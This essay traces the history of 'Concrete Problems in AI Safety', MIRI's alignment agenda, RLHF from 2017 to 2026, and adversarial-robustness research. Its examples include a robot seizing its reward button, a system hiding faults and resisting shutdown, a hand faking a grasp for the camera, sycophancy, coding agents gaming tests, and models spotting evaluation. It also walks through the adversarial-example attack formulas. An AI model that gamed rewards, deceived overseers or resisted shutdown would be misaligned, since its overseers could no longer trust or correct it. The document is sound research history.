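Open Philanthropy had closer ties to the authors. When Karnofsky announced "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", he described four of the six as "friends and technical advisors" of Open Philanthropy. He recommended the paper to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks from advanced AI were, and as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. The organisation had once doubted that the risks were tractable, and some of the best evidence against those doubts now came from its own advisers. Karnofsky disclosed the connection in his first paragraph,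 and a funder without much expertise needs outside advice. But he had himself worried about an echo chamber, and the six signatures should count as fewer than six independent judgements.

### "A kind of political project"

Olah gave the frankest account of the author list years later, in a filmed conversation among the co-founders of Anthropic, the AI company that he and Amodei helped to start. He called the paper almost "a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously at the time, so the goal was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable and to get credible researchers at different institutions to sign. He remembered a long period of talking to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. (Amodei's memory of how it began is less grand. He was putting off some other project, and has since forgotten what it was.)

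The authors had good reason to want several institutions represented. Readers could have taken a safety paper from Google alone as public relations. OpenAI had made safe AI one of its founding goals, so a paper from OpenAI alone might have looked like a statement of its official position. Critics could have said that a group of academics didn't know how companies build these systems. These objections were weaker against a paper that rival companies and two universities agreed on. The range of institutions also helped junior researchers. A doctoral student who wanted to work on side effects could point a doubtful supervisor to people at Stanford, Berkeley and Google who thought it was a real topic.

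In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it was particularly excited about the "cross-institutional collaboration" and invited readers to propose more joint papers. Christiano co-wrote that announcement, although the paper lists him under Berkeley, which gives some idea of how small this group of researchers was.

Another co-founder in the Anthropic conversation, a former physicist, remembered talking to Amodei about the paper. He had the impression that the "AI winter" had damaged AI researchers psychologically and that ambitious ideas were more or less off limits. (An AI winter is a period when the field fails to deliver on inflated promises and funding dries up.) Worrying much about powerful AI requires believing that AI could become powerful, so a researcher who raised the subject risked sounding both alarmist and boastful, and it was safer to raise it together with other researchers.

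However, if every problem has to seem reasonable to 20 colleagues, problems that already have a literature will get through easily, and a problem like machines that deceive their operators may not. This probably helps explain why safe exploration and distribution shift made the list despite their weak ties to Bostrom's scenarios. Olah said that the problems had not held up well and were "not really the right problems", but that the paper had been an important moment as a consensus-building exercise. He didn't say which problems he meant, and reward hacking, at least, is still a live problem in 2026. Even so, this is a striking assessment from a lead author, and it favours the bet on recruitment but counts against it on transfer.

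### Amodei's middle space

Amodei described his own aims in more technical terms. In *Transcript* (2016), Ariel Conn introduced a conversation between him and the risk researcher Seth Baum for the Future of Life Institute. Conn had watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer. She said speakers kept insisting that the talks should cover only short-term issues, and then brought up control, transparency and bias, which matter for advanced AI too.

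Amodei saw a gap between two bodies of work. Machine learning researchers had written about most of the safety problems he raised, but in scattered papers that seldom cited one another. Many of these papers predated the recent progress in neural networks, and they often dealt with a single application. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written about machines smarter than people. Amodei found this writing thought-provoking but thought it was too early to work on the subject. He wanted a "middle space" of principled thinking about systems that people were already building or would probably build in the next few years.

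He used ordinary examples, such as a speech recogniser that did terribly on unfamiliar accents. Google's photo software had labelled Black people as gorillas because its training pictures of people were mostly of white people, and it gave no warning that its labels might be unreliable. He most valued the "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a problem in a system, tests for it, finds one part of the problem but not another, and tries again.

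In his talk, Amodei used this to answer his former Baidu boss Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei agreed with much of the remark, but said that people can study overpopulation on Earth, and that if they do it well, much of what they learn may one day apply to Mars.

This answers Ng's objection about method well, but it assumes that Mars will resemble Earth in the relevant ways. A Martian colony might run out of air long before it became overcrowded, and studying crowded cities on Earth would not reveal that risk.

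A year later, Amodei was more open about the strategy. When Wiblin (2017) asked him in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* why he had written the paper, he said that machine learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about malicious machines rising up, or worried that discussing it would feed that fear. He considered this "a silly state of affairs". He said nobody could do research on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all tasks) because nobody could build it, so he wanted a "short term bridge", a conceptually similar problem that researchers could test now. He described an explicit strategy of connecting short-term problems to long-term ones so that people would stop treating the two as rivals.

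He also acknowledged that the final systems might be so different that the work turned out to be "mostly just ML work" with no relevance to their safety. He said he would be fairly happy with that outcome, because it would mean that nobody could have worked on safety any earlier, and he would have done some useful machine learning in the meantime. That's a reasonable attitude for a researcher choosing a career, but it is less reassuring to a donor who paid for the work to prevent a catastrophe, since companies were already paying for machine learning.

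### The press, and a sceptic's half-sentence

The paper came out on 21 June 2016. Six days later Amodei was on the programme of a technical workshop on AI safety and control, whose other speakers included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Tom Mitchell, a Carnegie Mellon professor and senior figure in machine learning. Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the workshop alongside a public one that the White House co-sponsored the next day. Amodei's answer to Ng probably comes from the technical workshop.

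Journalists liked the paper too. In its newsletter, MIRI noted coverage by Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review, and quoted Eric Schmidt, executive chairman of Google's parent company, who wrote that the right course was "not to panic—it's to get to work". Amodei told Baum that most headlines had said something like Google was getting practical about AI concerns, and that he was a little surprised at how well reporters had understood. The reporters may not all have been detached observers, since one who wrote about the paper left journalism for AI that year and later helped to found Anthropic.

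The most interesting endorsement came from Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and a vocal critic of warnings about AI, which he had complained were too vague for engineers to act on. He told MIT Technology Review that the new problems were specific enough for real research, and added, "It's the right people asking the right questions." Amodei repeated that remark to Baum as a sign of how positive the AI community had been, but left out the rest, in which Etzioni said that time would tell about the answers. Etzioni also thought it was still unclear whether the experiments would be of any practical use.

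Despite his approval, Etzioni called existential risk from AI "just way overblown" in a GeekWire interview the same year, and thought an asteroid much more likely to wipe out life on Earth. He was still debating the point that November with Dafoe and Russell (2016), who argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger comes from deploying, perhaps irreversibly, an optimiser more intelligent than the people who chose its objectives. The machine need not be malicious or conscious, they argued.

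The bet implied this kind of response, in which a sceptic welcomes the work without accepting the fear behind it. But this is also why the direction test matters, because a researcher who agrees with Etzioni about the asteroid may enjoy the five problems and have no reason to prefer the ones that bear on catastrophe.

It is hard to tell how many researchers did more than approve. Amodei told Baum he had never met anyone who said people shouldn't work on these problems. Baum thought indifference was the bigger obstacle. When he was an engineer and brought up the social effects of research, his colleagues heard him out and then told him to get back to work. Amodei didn't mind if a large fraction of the field behaved like that, as long as enough people took an interest, and he thought the number was rising. Since he had joined OpenAI that summer, several people had told him they wanted to work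 on safety, some of them new to machine learning and others who had been in the field for a while. This is direct evidence that people were being drawn to safety work, but it is one enthusiastic author's impression, and he gave no figures.

Amodei told Wiblin that OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017, a year after the paper. Its safety team was Amodei and Christiano, who had both co-written the paper, with a third person due to start within weeks. Most of their colleagues thought the issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do concrete safety work yet. When the pair published a first joint experiment with DeepMind, on learning from human preferences, some colleagues said they now understood what safety research could be. Others said it was machine learning and they couldn't see what it had to do with AGI.

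Outside the laboratories, a blogger who summarises computing research for practitioners covered "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in November 2017 and thought it very valuable just to have "a raised awareness" of how things might go wrong. An engineer could get that awareness from reading the paper in an afternoon, without changing jobs or research topics, so it would not show up in any count of safety researchers.

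### Friends with a different list

People who already worried about long-term risk were pleased. Krakovna called the paper a milestone and judged its problems relevant to both near-term and long-term safety, though she was not an outsider, having given detailed feedback on it. MIRI called the paper a "very promising" research agenda.

MIRI, however, was finishing its own agenda and published it the following month. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, set out eight topics, some of them close to the Google-led list. Others have no equivalent among that list's five problems. These include the problem of deceptive systems and how to build a system that stops once it has done a task well enough, without using ever more resources to do it perfectly. Taylor and colleagues were friendly about the overlap and credited conversations with Christiano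 for some of their topics. They said they had spent less time on areas with existing research to build on and more on entirely new ones, an emphasis unlikely to attract machine learning researchers.

They also held solutions to a stricter standard, which ruled out any method that works only because the system lacks some knowledge or hasn't found some strategy.

In *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, Taylor gives the example of a robot in a room full of sandwich ingredients. A person watches it and presses a button to rate how close it came to making a sandwich, and the rating is its reward. This works with a weak robot, which can do little besides move bread around and so can only raise its rating by making better sandwiches. Researchers could run the experiment for years and find every time that more capable robots make better sandwiches. But once a robot is capable enough, it can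 take the button from the person and press it itself, which earns a higher reward than making any sandwich. The earlier results were accurate but gave researchers no sign that this would happen.

The obvious fix of putting the button behind glass helps only until the robot can get through the glass or talk the person into opening it. Taylor would rather have a system that values the sandwich itself, but a capable enough robot of that kind would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. If just making the sandwich has a 99.9 per cent chance of success, part of the remaining 0.1 per cent is the chance that someone switches the robot off.

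Testing also gets harder. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that can represent what its programmers believe and want. If the programmers find a fault in its objective, they will fix it, and the system will then be unlikely to achieve its original objective. The system therefore has an incentive to hide the fault, but the empirical feedback loop depends on faults showing up in tests.

### A repair that failed on paper

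Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, made a similar argument in a talk at Google, which MIRI published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. His example gives the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia* a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. The broom's owner wants a button that suspends it. The broom will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button if it expects a higher score from working than from being suspended, and will try to get someone to press it if it expects the reverse.

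One repair is to add a correction $\theta$ to the broom's score whenever the button is on:

$$\theta = \max \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{normal}}] - \max \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{suspend}}]$$

Here $U_{\text{normal}}$ is the score for filling the cauldron and $U_{\text{suspend}}$ is the score for being suspended. If, for example, the broom can expect at best 0.9 from filling the cauldron and 1 from suspension, then $\theta$ is $-0.1$, both options are worth 0.9, and the broom has no reason to interfere with the button.

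The broom also has no reason to preserve the button. Soares explains that this objective makes the broom plan as if nobody will ever press the button. It would therefore approve a software update that deleted the button's code as clutter. MIRI had found no design that met all of its requirements at once.

This was good work. MIRI's researchers found the flaw without an experiment, by thinking about what the formula rewards, before anybody had built a system that could exploit it. But they were then stuck, which shows the weakness of the approach. Soares's test of whether people understand a problem is whether they could solve it with an unlimited computer. Chess has passed this test since Claude Shannon's work on it, because a program could search every line of play. Even with an unlimited computer, though, people could not write a program that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic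 side effects, and it is hard to see how a doctoral student in 2017 could have written a thesis on that problem.

### Two pass marks for one problem

The two agendas are easiest to compare on distribution shift. Taylor and colleagues say their version of the problem poses the same underlying technical challenge as the 2016 paper's. They illustrate it with an old story about a neural network that seemed to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. In its training pictures, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and the network had learned to detect brightness.

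Taylor describes "Knows What It Knows" learning, which works like a game. For each input $x_i$, the learner can give an estimate $\hat{y}_i$ of the true answer $y_i$, which is a probability. It loses if $|\hat{y}_i - y_i| > \varepsilon$ even once, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. It can instead answer "don't know" and see a label for that input. The aim is never to lose and to answer "don't know" as rarely as possible.

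In the tank story, such a learner would keep every rule that fits the pictures, such as one about the tank's shape and one about the brightness. When it is shown an American tank in sunshine, the two rules disagree, so it asks for the label, which eliminates the brightness rule. In the simplest case, with $N$ candidate rules and labels that are always right, it needs at most $N - 1$ questions, because each answer eliminates at least one rule.

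This guarantee holds only if the correct rule is among the candidates, and the known methods work only for small or very simple sets of rules. Neither condition holds for a large neural network. Engineers could build and sell the well-calibrated speech recogniser that the 2016 paper proposed, but it would still make mistakes. Taylor and colleagues consider a related technique whose answers include the right one about 95 per cent of the time, but judge it insufficient because a single error might matter too much. Ruling out even one error would be an absurd requirement for dictation software, but it makes more sense for a system that could do irreversible damage with one mistake.

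### The prosaic reply

Christiano called his answer "prosaic" AI alignment. He argued that people might build very powerful AI by scaling up and improving roughly the methods they already have, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. In that case, the systems that need aligning will be developed from present ones, so researchers can start working on alignment now. If they wait for a deeper theory, someone may build the powerful systems first.

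MIRI's machine learning agenda largely accepted this. Taylor's first listed assumption was that future systems would probably look like more powerful versions of present ones, though she wasn't confident of it. Christiano largely accepted the point about scaling. Taylor and colleagues cite him for the argument that if alignment techniques can't keep up with intelligence, a gap will open between what people can do safely with AI and what they can do efficiently. The two sides agreed on more than their reputations suggest, but they disputed whether a method must be good enough for far more capable systems from the start, or whether researchers can improve it as systems improve.

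Amodei took the second view. He told Wiblin that researchers should identify general problems, work on their short-term versions, and update their techniques as systems grow more powerful. He thought some problems would almost certainly arise only in very powerful systems, but had little confidence that anyone could identify them early.

This reflected a different estimate of the danger. Amodei saw no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity, but he did not accept that this was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem. He thought the chance that safety would become clear as AGI approached was perhaps more than half, and he compared his work to installing a fire alarm. An imperfect method that removes some of the ways disaster could happen is worth having if disaster is an unlikely accident, but someone who thinks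 disaster is the default would expect a method that stops working at high capability only to postpone it.

Because of this, the two sides would interpret the same experiment differently. Amodei would count it as progress if a method worked on one system and then, after some adjustment, on a stronger one. He said it would count against him if the final systems were so different that the earlier work was irrelevant. MIRI would learn much less from a run of successes, since the sandwich robot also succeeds repeatedly until it can reach the button. MIRI wanted an argument that the method would still work on a system that could find any available strategy. Amodei worried about that kind of argument because he thought long chains of reasoning easily lose contact with reality, and the strawberry example suggests that he had a point.

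Some observations should change both sides' views. One would be a safety method that keeps working in systems able to understand and circumvent it, even when they have a real opportunity to do so. A system that behaves well whenever it can tell that people are testing it, and badly when it can't, should shift views in the opposite direction. It would also help to know whether serious failures tend to appear first in small, correctable forms, because Amodei's plan of updating as systems improve depends on such warnings. The Atari-playing and speech recognition systems of 2016 were not capable enough to settle any of this.

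## Learning from human feedback: the follow-up that reached everyday use, 2017 to the present

A year after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Christiano and Amodei published an experiment on scalable oversight with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Their method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later helped turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. Probably no other research from the 2016 group has reached so many people, so RLHF should be the most likely case of near-term safety work helping long-term alignment.

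In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) consider tasks like scrambling an egg, where people can recognize a good result but can't write it down as a reward. Reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is too much for a person to watch and reward directly. They instead use the person's time to train a second program, the reward model, which learns to predict what the person would like and then supplies the reward.

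### How the 2017 method works

Three processes run side by side.

1. The agent acts, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks two clips of that behaviour, each a second or two long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, calls a tie, or skips the pair as impossible to compare.
3. The reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far.

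The third step needs a rule that connects rewards, which are numbers, with choices. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. It then predicts that the person will prefer clip 1 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

This is a logistic function of the difference between the two totals. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

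Suppose the person wants the robot to do a backflip. In clip 1 it tips backwards and falls over, and in clip 2 it hops on the spot. The reward model has so far learned to score staying upright highly, so it gives the fall a total reward of, say, 1 and the hop 2. The formula then gives a $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$ chance that the person prefers the fall. The person picks the fall, because it at least looks like the start of a flip.

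The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer, here $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$. If the person had picked the hop, the penalty would have been 0.31. Training raises the fall's total and lowers the hop's, with a push nearly three times as strong as the expected answer would have produced. Tipping backwards then earns more reward, so the agent does it more often, and the next clips show something closer to a flip.

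People also make mistakes. If the totals differ by 10, the formula gives one answer a probability of almost 1, and a careless click on the other adds a penalty of 10, enough to distort the model badly. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10 per cent chance that any answer is random, which limits the penalty to about 3.

### What a few hundred comparisons bought

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
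|---|---|---|
| Backflips by a simulated one-legged robot | 900 | Consistent flips, landing upright |
| A two-legged robot moving forward on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of human time |
| Keeping level with other cars in the racing game Enduro | about 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time, though changes of background confused it |
| Eight standard robotics tasks | 700 each | Close to training on the true reward |
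| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | Mixed: as good as the true reward or better on some, but no first level cleared on Q*bert |

Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice by the robot. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but it produced a clumsier flip. For some standard tasks, non-experts provided the feedback in as little as 30 minutes, as DeepMind (2017) advertised, but the researchers judged the backflips themselves.

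On ordinary Enduro, training on human feedback outperformed one standard algorithm trained on the real score, because the raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car, which the score does not. Christiano and colleagues also estimated that an Atari game cost only about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The reward model had captured part of the goal, and the agent pursued that part too far. Collecting comparisons throughout training largely fixed this.

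In the other failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to move between the object and the camera, so that it appeared on screen to be grasping it. As with Christiano's party planner, the result only looked good to the judge. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that raters could judge depth.

The idea of learning from comparisons already existed. Christiano and colleagues cite about ten earlier studies of reinforcement learning from human ratings or rankings, going back to 2011, and say that they follow the same basic approach as two of them. Their own contribution was to make the approach practical with large neural networks. The earlier studies matter for the additionality test because they show that academic research was already heading in this direction independently of the 2016 paper.

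### From robots to Reddit posts

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They started with a version of GPT-2, a language model that continues whatever text it receives, and used 5,000 human comparisons to teach it to continue stories in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred the result to the original model's text 86 per cent of the time.

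A language model that chases a reward can drift into gibberish that happens to score well, so they subtracted a penalty for drifting. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ on input $x$, the system maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)},$$

where $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the model in training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An output that has become 20 times as likely as it used to be loses about $3\beta$ points. This resembles the side-effect penalty in the 2016 paper, with the original model as the baseline in place of the undisturbed room.

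Summarization went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, Ziegler and colleagues' models were what they called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped the preamble. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers had asked raters to penalize inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying, and some raters may have treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy.

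The next team supervised its raters much more closely, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred summaries from the team's model of 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the human summaries. The gain came partly from length, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the models ended up writing summaries as long as the limit allowed. Controlling for length lowered the models' scores by about five points.

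Stiennon and colleagues cited concern about long-term safety as one of their motives. They wrote that a summariser's invented facts are easy to spot and do little harm, but that more powerful systems would probably make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

OpenAI's customers wanted help with hundreds of tasks besides summarising. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that often answered a request by writing more requests like it. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

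Raters preferred the result, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. On tasks where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although the training data contained very little of either. It was no less biased than GPT-3, and when users asked for toxic text it produced more of it, because it followed instructions better.

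The final training run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded from figures like these that alignment took little enough computing that companies might adopt it, and that it was a better investment than a bigger model for OpenAI's customers. The first conclusion is good news for safety. The second gave companies an ordinary business reason to use the method, so it is hard to believe they would have ignored it for long.

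ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) credits RLHF with enabling that success.

### What the assistants of 2026 have kept

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert describes three kinds of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, the model imitates good answers. Preference tuning, which includes RLHF, covers style and other qualities that are hard to define. In the newest kind, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one.

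Researchers have also changed preference tuning. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI replaces many of the human raters. In the filmed conversation, Anthropic's co-founders describe writing down a set of principles and having a model judge which behaviour fits them better, a task that relies on language models being good at multiple-choice exams.

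The companies now publish little about the mixture. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, describes training toward the values in a written constitution and still lists "preference selection" among its crowd workers' jobs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers, which also helps it follow written policies. Its short account of training does not mention human comparisons, but OpenAI may still use them.

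Verifiable rewards return in one respect to the approach used before 2017, because the objective is again written down, for example as a set of software tests. Coding agents can pass the tests without doing the job, so reward hacking has returned as a practical problem.

### Would it have come anyway?

Early in 2023, when ChatGPT was prominent in the news, Christiano defended his part in RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He wrote that before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they had no interest in the deeper problems with doing so. His more ambitious ideas, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also depended on such judgements. He argued that someone had to get RLHF, the simpler method, working first, and that it was hard to interest people in the problems it would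 leave unsolved before anyone had built it.

The most persistent critic in the comments replied that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. On this view, people who feared powerful AI had removed the obstacle to making it a popular product.

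Christiano thought this gave RLHF far too much credit. He pointed out that ChatGPT was free and easy to use, that the model underneath had improved, and that the public had not noticed how good language models already were. He thought training on good example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT would make very powerful AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, and the critic guessed eight to sixteen. Both guesses had very little basis, but they were closer than the tone of the argument suggests.

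OpenAI released text-davinci-002, a model trained by imitation, and then text-davinci-003, a successor trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, while another commenter found ChatGPT, which came out within days of the successor, much better at conversation than the older model. Both comparisons came up as evidence, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. The two text-davinci models may have had different training data, and the older one had learned from outputs that human reviewers rated highest, which is also a form of human feedback.

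The other comparison was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, whose hostile outbursts made headlines in February 2023. The critic believed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF and that the resulting product was unsellable. But this was an outsider's guess about the training, and others replied that Microsoft had done the imitation training badly.

Christiano's other defence was that RLHF would have arrived anyway. He thought that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would obviously have done this or something as good. The critic objected that Schulman had safety motives too. This objection is fair, because Schulman co-wrote the 2016 paper and so can't serve as an example of what would have happened without it. The critic also said that no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF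 system by then, except Anthropic, which shared many people with OpenAI.

The research record contains better evidence for Christiano's view. In 2019 Böhm and colleagues independently trained a reward model on human ratings of news summaries and optimised a summariser against it. Other researchers had already used human feedback in translation and dialogue. With several groups so close to the method and a business case as strong as InstructGPT's, it is hard to imagine the industry going without RLHF for more than a few years.

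Another commenter argued that if RLHF was inevitable, the safety researchers' work on it made no difference, and if it wasn't, they did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. He is right that the commenter's argument is too simple. But if the benefit is a head start, its value depends on what safety researchers did with the extra time, and his own account of that is less encouraging. He admitted that most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected the more ambitious ones to become interesting at a model size that turned out to be about a hundred times too small.

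So RLHF only weakly passes the additionality test. Safety researchers probably made it available sooner, and they shaped its early use, but companies would have wanted it for their own reasons.

### Safety as a reason to build bigger models

Safety and capabilities are even harder to separate in the history of the language models themselves. In the Anthropic conversation, Amodei calls RLHF "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough for it to work. He was probably exaggerating, since the co-founders also recall that OpenAI's safety team did the scaling work to forecast AI trends and so get others to take safety seriously. Still, Tom Brown and Amodei, who both co-wrote the 2017 preferences paper, are listed first and last on the paper that introduced GPT-3.

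Critics should therefore focus less on RLHF than on the help safety-minded people gave in training large language models, which Christiano himself thought was the stronger case for harm. Anyone who counts RLHF as a success of the bet should also attribute GPT-3 at least partly to it, or explain why GPT-3 would have come just as soon without those people. The 2016 paper had presented safety research as something any machine learning group could add to its normal work, but within four years safety research had become one of OpenAI's reasons for building the most capable language model in the world.

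### Rewarding what looks good

The other main complaint is that RLHF teaches the wrong behavior. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes a remark that the system does whatever makes the rater press "approve", "even if that means deceiving you". It also lists sycophancy, or insincere agreement with the user, which seems to increase with model size.

The experiments support the general point. The robot hand only looked successful on camera, the first summarisers copied because copying looked accurate, and the next ones wrote long summaries because raters liked them. When asked about firing a cannonball into a pumpkin, InstructGPT hedged, replying that nobody could accurately predict the result because too many factors were involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged because their instructions told raters to reward humility.

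Stiennon and colleagues also tried optimising a system more strongly against the same reward model. People liked the summaries more after a little optimisation, but with further optimisation their approval fell while the reward model's scores kept rising. The penalty for drifting exists partly to keep training from going that far.

Both sides of the 2016 argument can use this result. It supports MIRI's warning, since a reward that worked for a weak optimiser failed with a stronger one, much as the sandwich robot's button did. It also supports Amodei's hope that serious failures will first appear in small forms that people can correct, because the researchers found the problem in Reddit summaries and had a workable remedy.

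The method transferred very well to vastly more capable systems. In 2022, researchers fitted a reward to human judgments of GPT-3's answers with almost the same formula used for a one-legged robot's backflips in 2017. But the failures persisted too, and every repair depended on somebody noticing what was wrong. For example, adding white lines to show depth helps raters who can recognise a real grasp when judging a robot hand, but that kind of repair doesn't help a rater who couldn't tell whether an answer was right even after studying it all week.

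Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this limit. They wrote that working on current systems meant "not directly facing" the problems that arise only with superhuman ones, and described RLHF as a building block for methods that might. Christiano made a related argument for the technique, which is that researchers can now use it to produce realistic cases of a model misleading its overseer and study them. (Ajeya Cotra's "sandwiching" proposal was another attempt to make the hard case testable early.)

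Test results, as well as answers, have also become difficult to judge. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on a new set of alignment evaluations. But it warns that not observing failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because the model can sometimes recognise when it is being evaluated.

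## Robustness research and the complaint that it missed the target, 2017 to the present

While a few people at OpenAI and DeepMind worked on human feedback, many more machine learning researchers took up robustness. Some studied natural changes in a system's inputs, such as the noisy recordings in the 2016 paper, but it was more fashionable to study changes that an attacker makes on purpose. Some people who worried about extinction thought the bet on near-term problems was going wrong here. The work was competent and its authors could fairly call it safety research, but it seemed to do almost nothing about an AI that escapes human control.

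### How to fool an image classifier

In most of these papers, an adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a model gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to the effect in 2014. They took pictures that a good neural network labelled correctly, adjusted the pixels by amounts a person can hardly see, and got different labels.

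A crude classifier with invented numbers can show how this happens. The classifier takes a picture of a handwritten digit with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02 and adds up the results. It labels the digit a 3 if the total is positive and an 8 if the total is negative.

Suppose a picture of a 3 gets a total of 1. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.1, darkening those with positive weights and brightening the rest. If every pixel has room to change by that much, the total falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.02 ≈ 1.57, and the classifier labels the picture an 8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, shifting the total by only about 0.06.

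A neural network is more complicated than a sum, but an attacker with a copy of it can still calculate which way to move each pixel. Let $x$ be the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The simplest attack is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

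which moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss.

The number $\varepsilon$ also limits how much the picture may change. If $\delta$ is the whole change, the usual rule is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, meaning that no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. A common value for handwritten digits is 0.3, so a black pixel can turn dark grey but never white. A picture that has changed so little should still show the same digit, so a program can score the network's answers without anyone looking at the pictures.

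### Training against the attacker

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the contest between attacker and defender as one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

In the inner part, an attacker looks for the allowed change to a given picture that most increases the model's loss, and in the outer part, a defender looks for weights that keep the average loss small despite such changes.

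The attack starts at a random point within the limit and takes a small step that raises the loss. It brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit, then repeats. The network then trains on the altered picture with the correct label, and the attack starts again on the updated network. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that no other attack using the same kind of calculation would do much better.

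Their best network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, got 89 per cent of pictures right under the strongest attacks they tried. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figure was 46 per cent. The robust networks also had to be much larger than ordinary ones.

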